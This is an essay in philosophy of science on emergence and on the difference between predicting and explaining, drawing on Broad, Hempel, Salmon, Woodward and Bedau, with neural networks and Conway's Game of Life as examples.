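# Epistemic emergence: can a system that is unpredictable from its parts still be explained mechanistically?

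## What it means for behaviour to emerge from parts

Philosophers speak of emergence when a whole behaves in ways that its parts, taken one at a time, do not seem to account for. The usual examples come from chemistry, biology and the mind. Trained neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, are a newer example. The engineers who train such a network can print every number that determines what it computes, yet they learn what it can do largely by trying it, and the results sometimes surprise them. Since they are not missing any facts about the parts, either those facts are not enough to predict the network's behaviour, or they are enough and the engineers cannot work out what follows from them.

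A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output might be a score for each label the photograph could have or each word that could come next. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, feeds the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over many examples until the outputs are close to what the trainers want, and the weights then stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and the wiring diagram can work out the output for any single input by doing the same arithmetic the network does, layer by layer. Many language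 models pick the next word at random, but the same arithmetic gives each word's probability, and a record of the random draws makes the pick repeatable.

### System-level properties

What counts as a part depends on the system: atoms in a salt, units and their weights in a network. A system-level property is one that the whole has and no part has on its own. Such properties are common. For example, suppose a network has three units and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first unit switches on when at least one input is 1, the second when both are, and the third when the first is on and the second is off. The network outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). No single unit computes XOR on its own, yet the result is not mysterious once the units have been described. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) sets such cases aside because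 file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack, so a definition that required only this would make nearly everything emergent.

The word "emergent" also has two stronger senses. A property is strongly emergent if the parts and their arrangement do not fix or explain it even in principle, so that nature must contain something further, typically an extra law that holds only for wholes of that kind. A property is epistemically emergent if nobody can predict, derive or explain it from knowledge of the parts. Epistemic emergence is therefore a relation between a system and somebody's knowledge, and it leaves open whether nature contains anything extra. The two are easy to confuse because a strongly emergent property would also be impossible to deduce from the parts. But a failed deduction does not show that a property is strongly emergent, since a deduction can also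 fail because the calculation is too long or because an existing law has not yet been discovered.

### Broad's criterion

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the best-known early statement of strong emergence, the British philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) sought a position between two camps in biology. Mechanists held that the behaviour of a living body follows from the physics and chemistry of its constituents. Their opponents, whom Broad calls substantial vitalists, held that living things contain a special component that dead matter lacks. Broad wanted a view with no special component on which mechanists still could not account for the behaviour of the whole.

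For Broad, the characteristic properties of a whole made of A, B and C in a relation R are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of how A, B and C behave "in isolation or in other wholes" of a different form. His main example is silver chloride. Broad thought that a chemist of 1925 who had studied silver and chlorine separately, and other compounds of each, would still have to examine some silver chloride to find out what it is like. By contrast, someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will run from its construction and the general rules about springs, wheels and rigid bodies.

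Broad argues that explaining a whole always takes two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which those behaviours combine. When two taps fill a tank, for example, knowing the flow from each tap alone is not enough to work out how fast both together will fill it. They may share a pipe and slow each other down, or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes on mixing. People overlook the law of combination when it is familiar. For Broad, these cases differ in whether that law can be learned from other systems. We know the clock's law from other mechanical systems. With silver chloride, as far as he could tell, no law learned elsewhere applies, and the one linking the compound to its elements is "unique and ultimate", not a special case of any more general law.

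Broad still insists that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride. By this he means that the same elements in the same proportions and relations always yield a substance with those properties, and nothing else does. But he denies that anyone could predict those properties from the elements without having observed the compound.

Broad therefore expresses a claim about which laws nature contains as a claim about what someone can deduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes this as an epistemological criterion for a condition that Broad intends to be metaphysical. He saw the problem and tried to exclude human limitations by imagining a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent in Broad's sense, the archangel needs samples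 of silver chloride just as chemists do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* takes the archangel as proof that Broad's emergentism is about the world, since complexity cannot be what stops such a being. That seems right as a reading of what he meant, but the result of the test depends heavily on what the archangel knows at the start. If it already knows the law of combination for silver chloride, it can make the deduction. Nobody could carry out the test, either. Broad's evidence was that chemists had found no general law, which is why he kept adding "so far as we know".

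Quantum mechanics accounted for chemical bonding in the late 1920s, and most claims of emergence in chemistry were then abandoned. Broad had allowed for this possibility, since he treated the status of chemistry as an empirical question. But he thought sensory qualities would be unpredictable even in a fully mechanistic world. He argued that an archangel in such a world could deduce the structure of ammonia and every change it causes in the nose and nerves, but still not know what ammonia smells like. This argument does not depend on what chemists knew in 1925, and it is much stronger than his argument about chemistry.

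### Emergence relative to a theory

On Broad's understanding of emergence, quantum mechanics showed that silver chloride had never been emergent and that people had been wrong about it. Hempel and Oppenheim, writing in 1948 on the logic of scientific explanation, proposed a different description. They argued that calling a property emergent is an incomplete statement, like calling a town "north", and that no one can judge it until three things are specified.

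Whether a property counts as emergent depends first on what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall follows by addition from the volumes of its bricks, but not from the volumes of its molecules. It also depends on which attributes of the parts a reasoner may use. If every attribute is allowed, the deduction becomes trivial, because one attribute of silver is that it combines with chlorine to form a compound with the properties of silver chloride. This point is credited to the philosopher Kurt Grelling. If too few attributes are allowed, too many properties count as emergent. For example, the voltage of a set of batteries does not follow from the voltages of the single batteries unless one also knows how they are connected. Finally, it depends on the theory available for the deduction. Even the weight of a molecule follows from the weights of its atoms only with the help of a law that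 weights add up, and relativistic physics has shown that law to be slightly wrong.

Their definition combines these. The occurrence of a characteristic W in an object w is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if nobody can use T to deduce that occurrence from a description of the Pt-parts of w that covers every attribute in G. Changing any of the three can change whether the occurrence is emergent. For example, the XOR network's behaviour is emergent if the description lists only the units and their switching rules, but not if it also includes which unit feeds which.

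On this account, silver chloride was emergent relative to the theories of 1925 and stopped being so when the theories improved, although the substance had not changed. Emergence in this sense is "indicative of the scope of our knowledge at a given time". Hempel and Oppenheim read the claim that life or mind is emergent in the same way, as meaning only that no micro-level theory yet explains large classes of biological and psychological phenomena. They also complained that the older doctrine's belief in absolute unpredictability encourages scientists to give up.

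Mendeleev's prediction of germanium counts directly against Broad's argument about silver chloride. Broad wrote that it would be useless to compare compounds in general with their elements in the hope of finding a law that predicts the properties of new compounds. But in 1871 Mendeleev had used the periodic pattern among known elements to predict an unknown element, including various properties of the element and several of its compounds. Chemists discovered germanium in 1886.

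This refutes the claim that one must always have a sample in hand, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of Broad's position. Mendeleev extrapolated from a regularity across many substances without deducing anything from the inner structure of atoms, and Broad had himself allowed that chemists can find laws connecting some properties of compounds with their composition by varying one constituent at a time. Grelling's triviality objection also mostly fails against Broad, because the words "in isolation or in other wholes" already exclude the attributes that would make the deduction trivial. The third blank is the serious problem for Broad, because his criterion refers to what is deducible "in theory" without specifying which theory, and the examples he could offer from chemistry all depended on the theory of his day.

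Strong emergence is still a meaningful idea even if emergence is relative to a theory, because one can ask whether a property would remain underivable given the complete and true theory of the parts and every fact about their arrangement. Chalmers defines strong emergence in roughly this way, as a failure of deduction even in principle, and he thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola doubt strong emergence in general. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), they point out that physics already makes definite predictions for the particles in a brain, so a strongly emergent consciousness would require those predictions to fail there. Their objection applies most strongly to emergent behaviour, which Chalmers distinguishes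 from an emergent quality that could accompany physical events without altering them. He knows of no compelling evidence for emergent behaviour, though he leaves quantum measurement open as a possible case.

### Three uses of "weak emergence"

Most of the cases that scientists call emergent are meant to be weaker than this, but philosophers define "weak emergence" in different ways. Mark Bedau introduced the term in 1997 to fit the models of complexity science, and he applied it to system-level properties that can be derived from the micro-level facts, but only by simulation. Chalmers refers his readers to Bedau's paper but calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), Jessica Wilson counts a feature as Weakly emergent if it depends on a base feature and has some, but not all, of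 that base feature's causal powers. Thirst is her kind of example. It depends on a particular state of the body, but a thirsty person would have reached for the drink even if the thirst had depended on a different bodily state. Her Strong emergence requires a power that the base feature lacks.

These definitions can give different answers even in ordinary cases. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by one simple rule, and in some of them small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Gliders are unexpected to someone who has only read the rule, but hardly so to someone who has watched them for years. Whether they still count as weakly emergent under Chalmers's definition, which he calls a first approximation, depends on how one interprets "unexpected". Bedau's definition depends on whether there is any way to work out the pattern without stepping through the updates,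 not on the viewer's experience. Wilson's depends on what the glider can cause, so she classes Bedau's account, along with those of Broad and of Hempel and Oppenheim, among those that use "epistemic criteria". Reference works differ too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak" for any emergence compatible with the view that physical facts determine everything, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties it to unpredictability.

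From here on, we use "weak emergence" only in Bedau's sense, which is at least explicit about the kind of derivation it permits. Surprise is a poor basis for a definition because, as Carroll and Parola complain, it depends on individual judgment. They add that "impossible to derive" is also hard to make precise, because a property that seems underivable may simply not have been derived yet.

In a note that he wrote in 1990 and attached to the later paper, Chalmers lists neural networks among his core examples of emergence, along with cellular automata, biological evolution and an operating system that bogs down at around 35 users. He says that in each case the high-level property can be deduced from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty". This is hard to dispute for a trained network, because its weights and input fix its output by arithmetic. Its behaviour is therefore not a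 candidate for strong emergence. It may well be epistemically emergent, but only relative to a stated body of knowledge and a stated amount of work. An engineer with every weight and an hour to spend could fail to predict behaviour that Broad's archangel could deduce.

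## Why predicting something and explaining it are different achievements

Broad, Hempel and Oppenheim all defined emergence by a failure of deduction. In the same 1948 paper, Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that both explaining an event and predicting it mean deducing it. If they were right, a behaviour that cannot be predicted from complete knowledge of the parts cannot be explained from that knowledge either. Most philosophers of science had given up this close tie by the late 1960s, as Heather Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). The reasons are easiest to see in everyday examples.

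### The deductive-nomological model

If you plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then climbs. Hempel and Oppenheim explain that the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands too, and by much more than the glass. This explanation combines particular facts, such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

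On the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), every explanation of this kind is a deductive argument:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ: statements of the particular conditions
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ: general laws
- Therefore E: a description of the event

The argument has to meet four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one law, and the deduction must fail without it. The premises must also be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered asking only for well-supported premises, but then a correct explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct. Requiring a law excludes generalisations that merely happen to be true. One of Hempel's examples is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964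 are bald, which does not explain why any particular member is bald.

In this scheme, explanation and prediction differ only in timing. The same argument explains E if someone finds the premises after E has happened, and predicts E if someone derives it from the premises beforehand. This symmetry thesis sets a high standard for explanations. Hempel and Oppenheim reject "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first but left the second open.

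### Predictions that do not explain

A prediction can be correct without explaining what it predicts. When the reading on a barometer drops sharply, a storm usually follows. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), Wesley Salmon supposes for the sake of argument that this is a strict law. The reading and the law then entail the storm, and the deduction meets all four requirements of the deductive-nomological model of explanation. But the reading does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions in the region cause both. Salmon makes the same point about the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides follow the position and phase of the moon, and they could have deduced the next high tide from that regularity. The regularity had no explanation until Newton supplied the causal connection.

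Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example is harder to avoid. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ on level ground, where θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Because light travels in straight lines, anyone can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. Both deductions are valid and use a law, but the height explains the shadow's length, while the shadow's length doesn't explain the height. Deducing the height counts as a prediction, even though the pole is already there, if "prediction" in the symmetry thesis means any inference from the known to the unknown, as Salmon reads it. Douglas also ties prediction to what the predictor knows rather than to the date of the event.

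Hempel discussed a similar case. Small white spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots don't explain it. Hempel replied that "the spots are always followed by measles" may not be a law, since injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce spots without the full disease. His reply would also deal with the barometer, because pumping air out of a box that holds the barometer lowers the reading without bringing on a storm. But it does not help with the flagpole, where the law is sound and the deduction runs from effect to cause. Hempel also considered requiring that the conditions come before the event, but declined to adopt that rule. It would not be enough either, because the barometer drops before the storm arrives.

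A deduction can also fail to explain because its premises are irrelevant. The generalization "all hexed salt dissolves in water" is true without exception, and it entails that table salt under a spell will dissolve in water, but the spell has no effect on whether it dissolves. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Salmon's remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The philosopher Alan Baker thinks that some computer simulations also predict an outcome without explaining it.

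### Explanations that could not have predicted

Michael Scriven disputed the other claim, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated through its earlier stages. About 25% of these people get it, according to Salmon, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should predict that the patient will not get paresis. If the patient gets it anyway, Scriven argued, the doctor can still explain why, because syphilis is the only thing that causes it.

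Hempel replied that the explanation is incomplete. Paresis so rarely follows syphilis that the infection alone cannot adequately explain it. He argued that a necessary condition does not in general explain what it is necessary for. Otherwise, we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

Hempel used skin cancer to show what a complete explanation might look like. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, but many people who receive it stay healthy. Hempel supposed that only some people are sensitive to radiation. When a doctor knows that a patient was exposed and later developed cancer, those two facts support the hypothesis that the patient is sensitive. Exposure, sensitivity and the law that exposed sensitive people develop cancer then entail that the patient develops cancer. Nobody could have used this argument to predict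 the cancer, because the only test for sensitivity was to expose people and wait. But Hempel saw no reason in principle why researchers could not find another test.

Salmon thinks that Scriven's paresis case does not refute the symmetry thesis in its original, purely deductive form. In that form, the claim that every explanation is a potential prediction means only that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises, so there can be no counterexample. But by 1965 Hempel also accepted statistical explanations, as long as they made the event highly probable, and Salmon finds the case "quite telling" against this broader version of the thesis. It shows that people accept explanations of improbable events, and Hempel can exclude such explanations only by insisting on high probability.

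Hempel is right that syphilis does not explain why this patient developed paresis when most other infected patients did not. But it does explain why this patient developed it when an uninfected neighbour did not. Similarly, the lottery ticket does not explain why the man won when other ticket-holders lost, but it does explain why he could win when his brother, who never bought a ticket, could not. Hempel's hidden condition is also only a conjecture about what medicine will find. If an explanation must include that condition, nobody has yet explained any case of paresis, although doctors already know enough to prevent the disease with penicillin.

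### Deducing an event after it has happened

Scriven also discussed a bridge that collapses. Suppose the only possible causes are excessive load, external damage and metal fatigue. If investigators rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue, they can conclude that fatigue caused the collapse, but they know the fatigue was severe enough to do so only because the bridge fell. Hempel calls such explanations "self-evidencing" because the event being explained is an essential part of the evidence for one of the premises.

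Self-evidencing explanations are not circular. Someone who asks why the bridge fell already accepts that it fell, and the collapse is evidence for one of the explanation's premises without being a premise itself. These explanations can also be very well supported. Astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that its atmosphere contains elements, such as hydrogen and calcium, that absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence of those elements, but optical theory can make that evidence very strong.

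Hempel did not think such cases threatened the symmetry thesis, because he claimed only that investigators could have predicted the event *if* they had known all the premises beforehand. This is a fair defence of the thesis as he stated it, but it leaves open whether anyone was actually in a position to make the prediction. An inspector who knows a bridge's materials and loads may be unable to predict its collapse, yet able to deduce it the next day from further knowledge, including how severe the fatigue was. The inspector's failure to predict the collapse does not show that it was inexplicable.

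Deducing an event afterwards is also riskier than predicting it. Douglas cites J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding can come entirely from overconfidence and hindsight, when people settle on a story they would never have constructed in advance. Someone who already knows the result can also adjust a theory until it fits. Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers still disagree about how much extra support a successful prediction gives a theory.

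### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, set out in a 2003 book, holds that we explain an outcome by identifying factors that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. The sociologist Duncan Watts, in *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, summarises Woodward's question as "What would have happened to Y had X been different?" This account drops the requirement that an explanation show that the outcome was to be expected.

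The relevant kind of change is an intervention, which is a change to X from outside that can affect Y only through X. Changes that can affect Y in other ways can mislead. For example, lowering the air pressure over a whole region would lower the barometer's reading and might also bring a storm, but it would not show that the storm depends on the reading. To test that, someone has to change the reading alone.

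We can distinguish explanation from mere prediction in the earlier cases by asking what would happen if we intervened. Holding the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm. Sawing the 10-metre flagpole in half shortens its shadow to 5 metres, but lengthening the shadow by holding up a board near its tip does not change the pole's height. Salt dissolves just as well without the spell. We can predict storms well from a barometer as long as nobody interferes with it, but an explanation has to identify a dependence that would hold even if somebody did.

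The account also explains why Scriven's doctor seemed to know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* offers a rough sufficient condition based on Woodward's work, using the example of a cat that dies after someone introduces a radioactive source and an atom happens to decay. Introducing the source explains the death if both occurred, if the cat would not have died without the source, and if the probability of death is above zero on at least some other occasions when someone introduces such a source. The condition sets no higher minimum probability. Untreated syphilis therefore explains a case of paresis even if the probability of paresis is only 25%, since the patient would not have developed it without syphilis. Skin cancer is less straightforward because a patient might have developed a tumour without the radiation, so knowing that the patient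 was exposed does not establish that the tumour depended on the exposure.

Someone who shares Hempel's outlook could object that Woodward uses causal language to define an intervention, whereas Hempel wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws and regularities. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to reduce causation to something else, but it matters much less for deciding which accounts explain, because people can often carry out the relevant interventions and see what happens.

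### What an explanation must still predict

An explanation has testable consequences even when it could not have predicted the event it explains. If untreated syphilis is the only cause of paresis, treating infected patients in time should prevent it. If about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis, roughly 250 out of 1,000 should do so, even though nobody can say which ones. A purely predictive model need not support any claim about treatment. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* warns that models trained for prediction may learn patterns that fail when conditions change.

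Douglas defends a tie of this looser kind. She agrees that the symmetry thesis was too strict, because it required an explanation to predict the very event it explains. In her view, a scientific explanation must instead help people make new predictions, which they can use to test it. For example, Torricelli explained why a lift pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet by proposing that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe. His explanation led to new predictions about mercury rather than the pump. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so air should support a column of mercury only a little under two and a half feet high, which Torricelli confirmed. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed that by carrying a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme.

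Douglas regards an explanation that yields no predictions as unscientific, like Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. Cleland, however, argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that researchers often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions. They also rarely reject these hypotheses when predictions fail, because the predictions are usually too vague to decide the matter. Douglas's examples from evolutionary biology are more precise, such as the prediction that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. A similar dispute concerns agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* objects to Epstein's view that predictive capacity should play only a minor role in judging explanations. Watts, Beck and colleagues argue in *Explanation,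 Prediction, And Causality* that social scientists should care about prediction even if they have no interest in forecasting.

Douglas seems right about how scientists should check explanations, but her requirement is less convincing as a definition of explanation. A correct account of why a bridge fell would still explain the collapse if nobody ever used it to inspect another bridge, though it would be hard to know that the account was correct without such tests.

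### Four combinations

Prediction and explanation both depend on what somebody knows. A behaviour is unpredictable from a body of knowledge if nobody can use that knowledge to state the behaviour in advance, to a given precision and at a given cost. It is inexplicable from a body of knowledge if nobody can use that knowledge to say why it occurs, even after observing it. All four combinations occur:

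| | Explicable | Inexplicable |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A lunar eclipse, from the laws of celestial mechanics and the earlier positions of the earth, sun and moon | The tides, from what sailors knew before Newton |
| **Unpredictable** | One patient's paresis, from the fact that the patient has untreated syphilis | The moment at which a single radon atom decays, from quantum mechanics |

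New knowledge can change whether something is predictable or explicable. Newton's theory explained the tides, which people could already predict. Paresis is already explicable, and it would become predictable if researchers found a test that showed which syphilis patients would develop it.

The radon atom is the most disputed entry. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so physicists can predict that very nearly half of a large sample will decay in that time. For a single atom they can give only a probability, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no hidden condition determines when it will decay. Salmon held at one stage that citing the correct probability, along with every factor that affects it, explains an improbable outcome as well as a probable one. On that view the decay, like paresis, can be explained even though it could not be predicted. But then the same facts would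 explain either outcome, whether the atom decayed today or not. Salmon accepted this, though he admitted that many people would find it unintuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an alternative, that quantum mechanics explains only the probabilities, not individual events. That seems more natural, because nothing in the theory distinguishes an atom that decays today from one that lasts another week.

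## Behaviour that can be derived only by simulation

Paresis is hard to predict because doctors are missing a fact about the patient. Other behaviour is hard to predict even when all the facts are known, because the only way to derive it is to work through every intermediate step. Bedau calls such behaviour weakly emergent.

### The definition

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system S made of small parts, each with a microstate, such as whether a cell in a grid is on or off. A rule D, the microdynamic, governs how the microstates change over time. A macrostate P is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of microstates but usually leaves out most of their detail, such as the number of cells that are on. Bedau calls P weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the system's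 starting state, plus whatever enters or leaves if the system is open, and the result of every chance event if D involves chance.

Simulating a system means applying its rule to every part in its starting state, then to the result, and so on up to the time of interest. The alternative is a short-cut derivation, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time directly. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003), Bedau rewrote the definition so that a property P of a system S must be "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". The micro facts are the rule, the state and location of every part, and any outside influences or chance events. He added that P must be a kind of property that no single part could have, and that the whole must be nothing more than its parts in their arrangement.

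The words "can be derived" exclude strong emergence, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic". A weakly emergent property is not mysterious in this way, because anyone with the micro facts and enough computing time can derive it. Bedau accepts that such a property is therefore predictable in principle, unlike Broad's emergent properties.

Without the words "only by simulation", the definition would cover every property that a whole has and its parts lack. Some of these properties are easy to derive from the parts, and philosophers call them resultant. For example, no point on a circle is circular, but anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle.

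### The R pentomino

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells update at once:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

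The R pentomino is a group of five live cells shaped roughly like the letter R. Here are its first three steps, with # for a live cell:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3
. . . .    . . . .    . . # .    . # # .
. . # #    . # # #    . # # .    . # # #
. # # .    . # . .    # . . #    # . . #
. . # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

At the start, the middle cell of the R has four live neighbours, so it dies. The dead cells to its upper left and lower left have exactly three each, so they come alive. The other four live cells have two or three and survive, which makes six live cells. In the second step two cells die and three come alive, which makes seven, and in the third step two come alive and none die, which makes nine. According to OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, the count continues 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11.

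Some patterns in the Game of Life grow forever. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and a pattern that keeps emitting gliders adds live cells without limit. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino grows forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* puts the final population at 116 cells. Thirty of these belong to six gliders that have already left the region and will keep travelling, so the pattern keeps spreading even though its population has stopped growing.

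Bedau contrasts this with an automaton he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and no cell ever dies. A single live cell becomes a 3-by-3 square after one step, a 5-by-5 square after two, and a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps. After 1,103 steps it is 2,207 cells wide and contains 4,870,849 live cells. We can calculate this without simulating the earlier steps, so the size of the square is not weakly emergent, even though the cells follow a simple local rule, as they do in Conway's game.

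### How strong is "only"?

Bedau means that no short-cut derivation exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino, we would learn that its behaviour had never been weakly emergent. Bedau's imagined "Laplacian supercalculator" computes far faster than any human or machine and, like Broad's archangel, is free of human limitations, but it would still have to go through the steps. Simulating a system still seems to be a way of predicting it, because a fast computer can compute the state at step 1,103 long before a slow one gets there. Some philosophers apply a stricter standard and doubt that watching a system unfold counts as prediction.

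It is hard to prove that no short cut exists. Conway proved that gliders and other Life patterns can be arranged to carry out any computation. Because the halting problem is undecidable, it follows that no single procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But this result concerns all patterns together, so it does not show that the R pentomino in particular lacks a short cut, and Bedau says he knows of no proof that it lacks one. He relies instead on nobody having found a short cut, much as Broad relied on chemists' failure to find a general law for silver chloride. Bedau's position is somewhat better because, unlike Broad, he knows the complete rule.

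He also came to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree. In the standard case, one can derive a property only by a finite, feasible simulation. In a slightly weaker kind, a short cut exists in principle, but in practice people have to simulate. A slightly stronger kind would need a simulation that is infinite or too large to run.

### An explanation that cannot be compressed

A derivation need not explain anything, as the flagpole and its shadow showed, so Bedau (2008) helps his case in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* by restating the definition in terms of explanation. He means a generative explanation, which correctly traces how the parts produce the behaviour over time. Giving one requires following each local interaction to the next, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". The behaviour is weakly emergent if it has such an explanation but the explanation is incompressible,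 meaning that no shorter one is true, complete and accurate. In a note, he says that his earlier talk of derivation did not commit him to Hempel's model of explanation and that he is content with a looser notion.

On this version, weakly emergent behaviour always has a micro-level explanation, but not a short one. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, object that this condition is too easy to meet. If a complete explanation has to include every causal step, then no shorter explanation can be complete, whatever the system. This would be true even of Spreading Life, where a full history of every cell over 1,103 steps is enormous. To distinguish the two automata, Bedau has to let an account that skips steps, like the formula for the square, count as a short cut. Thorén and Gerlee find more promise in his claim that states further in the future take more computation to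 derive. This does distinguish the cases, because running the R pentomino for twice as many steps takes roughly twice the computation, whereas the formula for the square takes hardly any more for step 1,000 than for step 10.

### Debris and glider guns

An irregular heap of debris in the Game of Life might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. Bedau thinks the only explanation for this stream is the combined history of all the cells involved. That history is too tangled to follow without simulating the heap, and he calls this kind of autonomy from the micro level "merely epistemological".

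A glider gun, a pattern that goes through a fixed cycle and releases a glider each time, can produce an identical stream. The one Bedau illustrates releases a glider every 46 steps. The histories of its cells account for the six gliders here too, but there is also a macro-level explanation, which is that the pattern is a gun and guns emit gliders at regular intervals. From that explanation we can infer what would have happened in other circumstances. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have produced six more just like them. A gun made of quite different cells could have produced the same stream.

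Traffic works in a similar way. If a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late, one could trace how each car blocked the next. But this would obscure the fact that everyone would still have been late with different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level. Bedau calls such cases robust and holds that their autonomy is "ontological", because the regularity exists whether or not anybody needs it to make sense of the details.

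In the 2008 paper, Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence is just in the mind. The first is that real emergence would require wholes to have irreducible powers over their parts. The second is that people call something emergent only because they do not know its simpler explanation, and the third is that an explanation is complex only by human standards. Bedau answers that weak emergence involves a distinctive kind of complex pattern in the causal network itself, which exists independently of anyone's mind. He had already answered the last two reasons in earlier papers, because a property is not weakly emergent if a short cut exists, even an undiscovered one, and because the supercalculator has no human weaknesses.

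Bedau's reply to the first reason is less decisive. He agrees that a glider gun has no powers beyond those of its cells working together, so anyone who reserves "ontological" for new powers will still call his view epistemological, as Wilson does. He has shown that the difference between a gun and a heap of debris does not depend on the observer, but whether to call that difference "ontological" is partly a question of terminology.

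### Where simulation ends

Alan Baker, who thinks that some simulations predict without explaining, examined Bedau's definition in 2010. He agrees that it does not depend on human limitations. Likewise, mathematicians define an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but irrationality does not depend on anyone's skill. The comparison works only if "simulation" is about as clear as "ratio", and Baker argues that it is not.

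Simulating a system means tracking every part at every step, so whether a derivation counts as a simulation depends on what counts as a part or a step. Baker imagines fluid on a sphere that circulates at one constant speed in the northern hemisphere and at another in the southern. Two simple formulas describe it completely, but if the hemispheres count as parts, working out each one separately begins to look like a simulation. Baker answers that the formulas can give the fluid's state at any future time directly, whereas a simulation has to go through the times in between. However, most natural systems change continuously, so the modeller has to choose the time steps as well as the parts. Requiring a simulation to leave out nothing would not help, because a complete simulation of a real system would come close to being a copy of it.

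This objection is weaker against the Game of Life, where the rule itself specifies the cells and the steps, but Baker finds a difficulty there too. People ignore the empty regions of the infinite grid because they can see from the rule that a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. And when the R pentomino reaches step 1,103, further simulation could never show that it will stay stable forever, so this has to be shown by argument. A 2-by-2 block, for example, never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and so survives, while each dead cell around the block has at most two and so stays dead. The argument must also show that the six departing gliders will never run into anything. The limit on the R pentomino's growth therefore follows partly from simulation and partly from ordinary mathematical reasoning.

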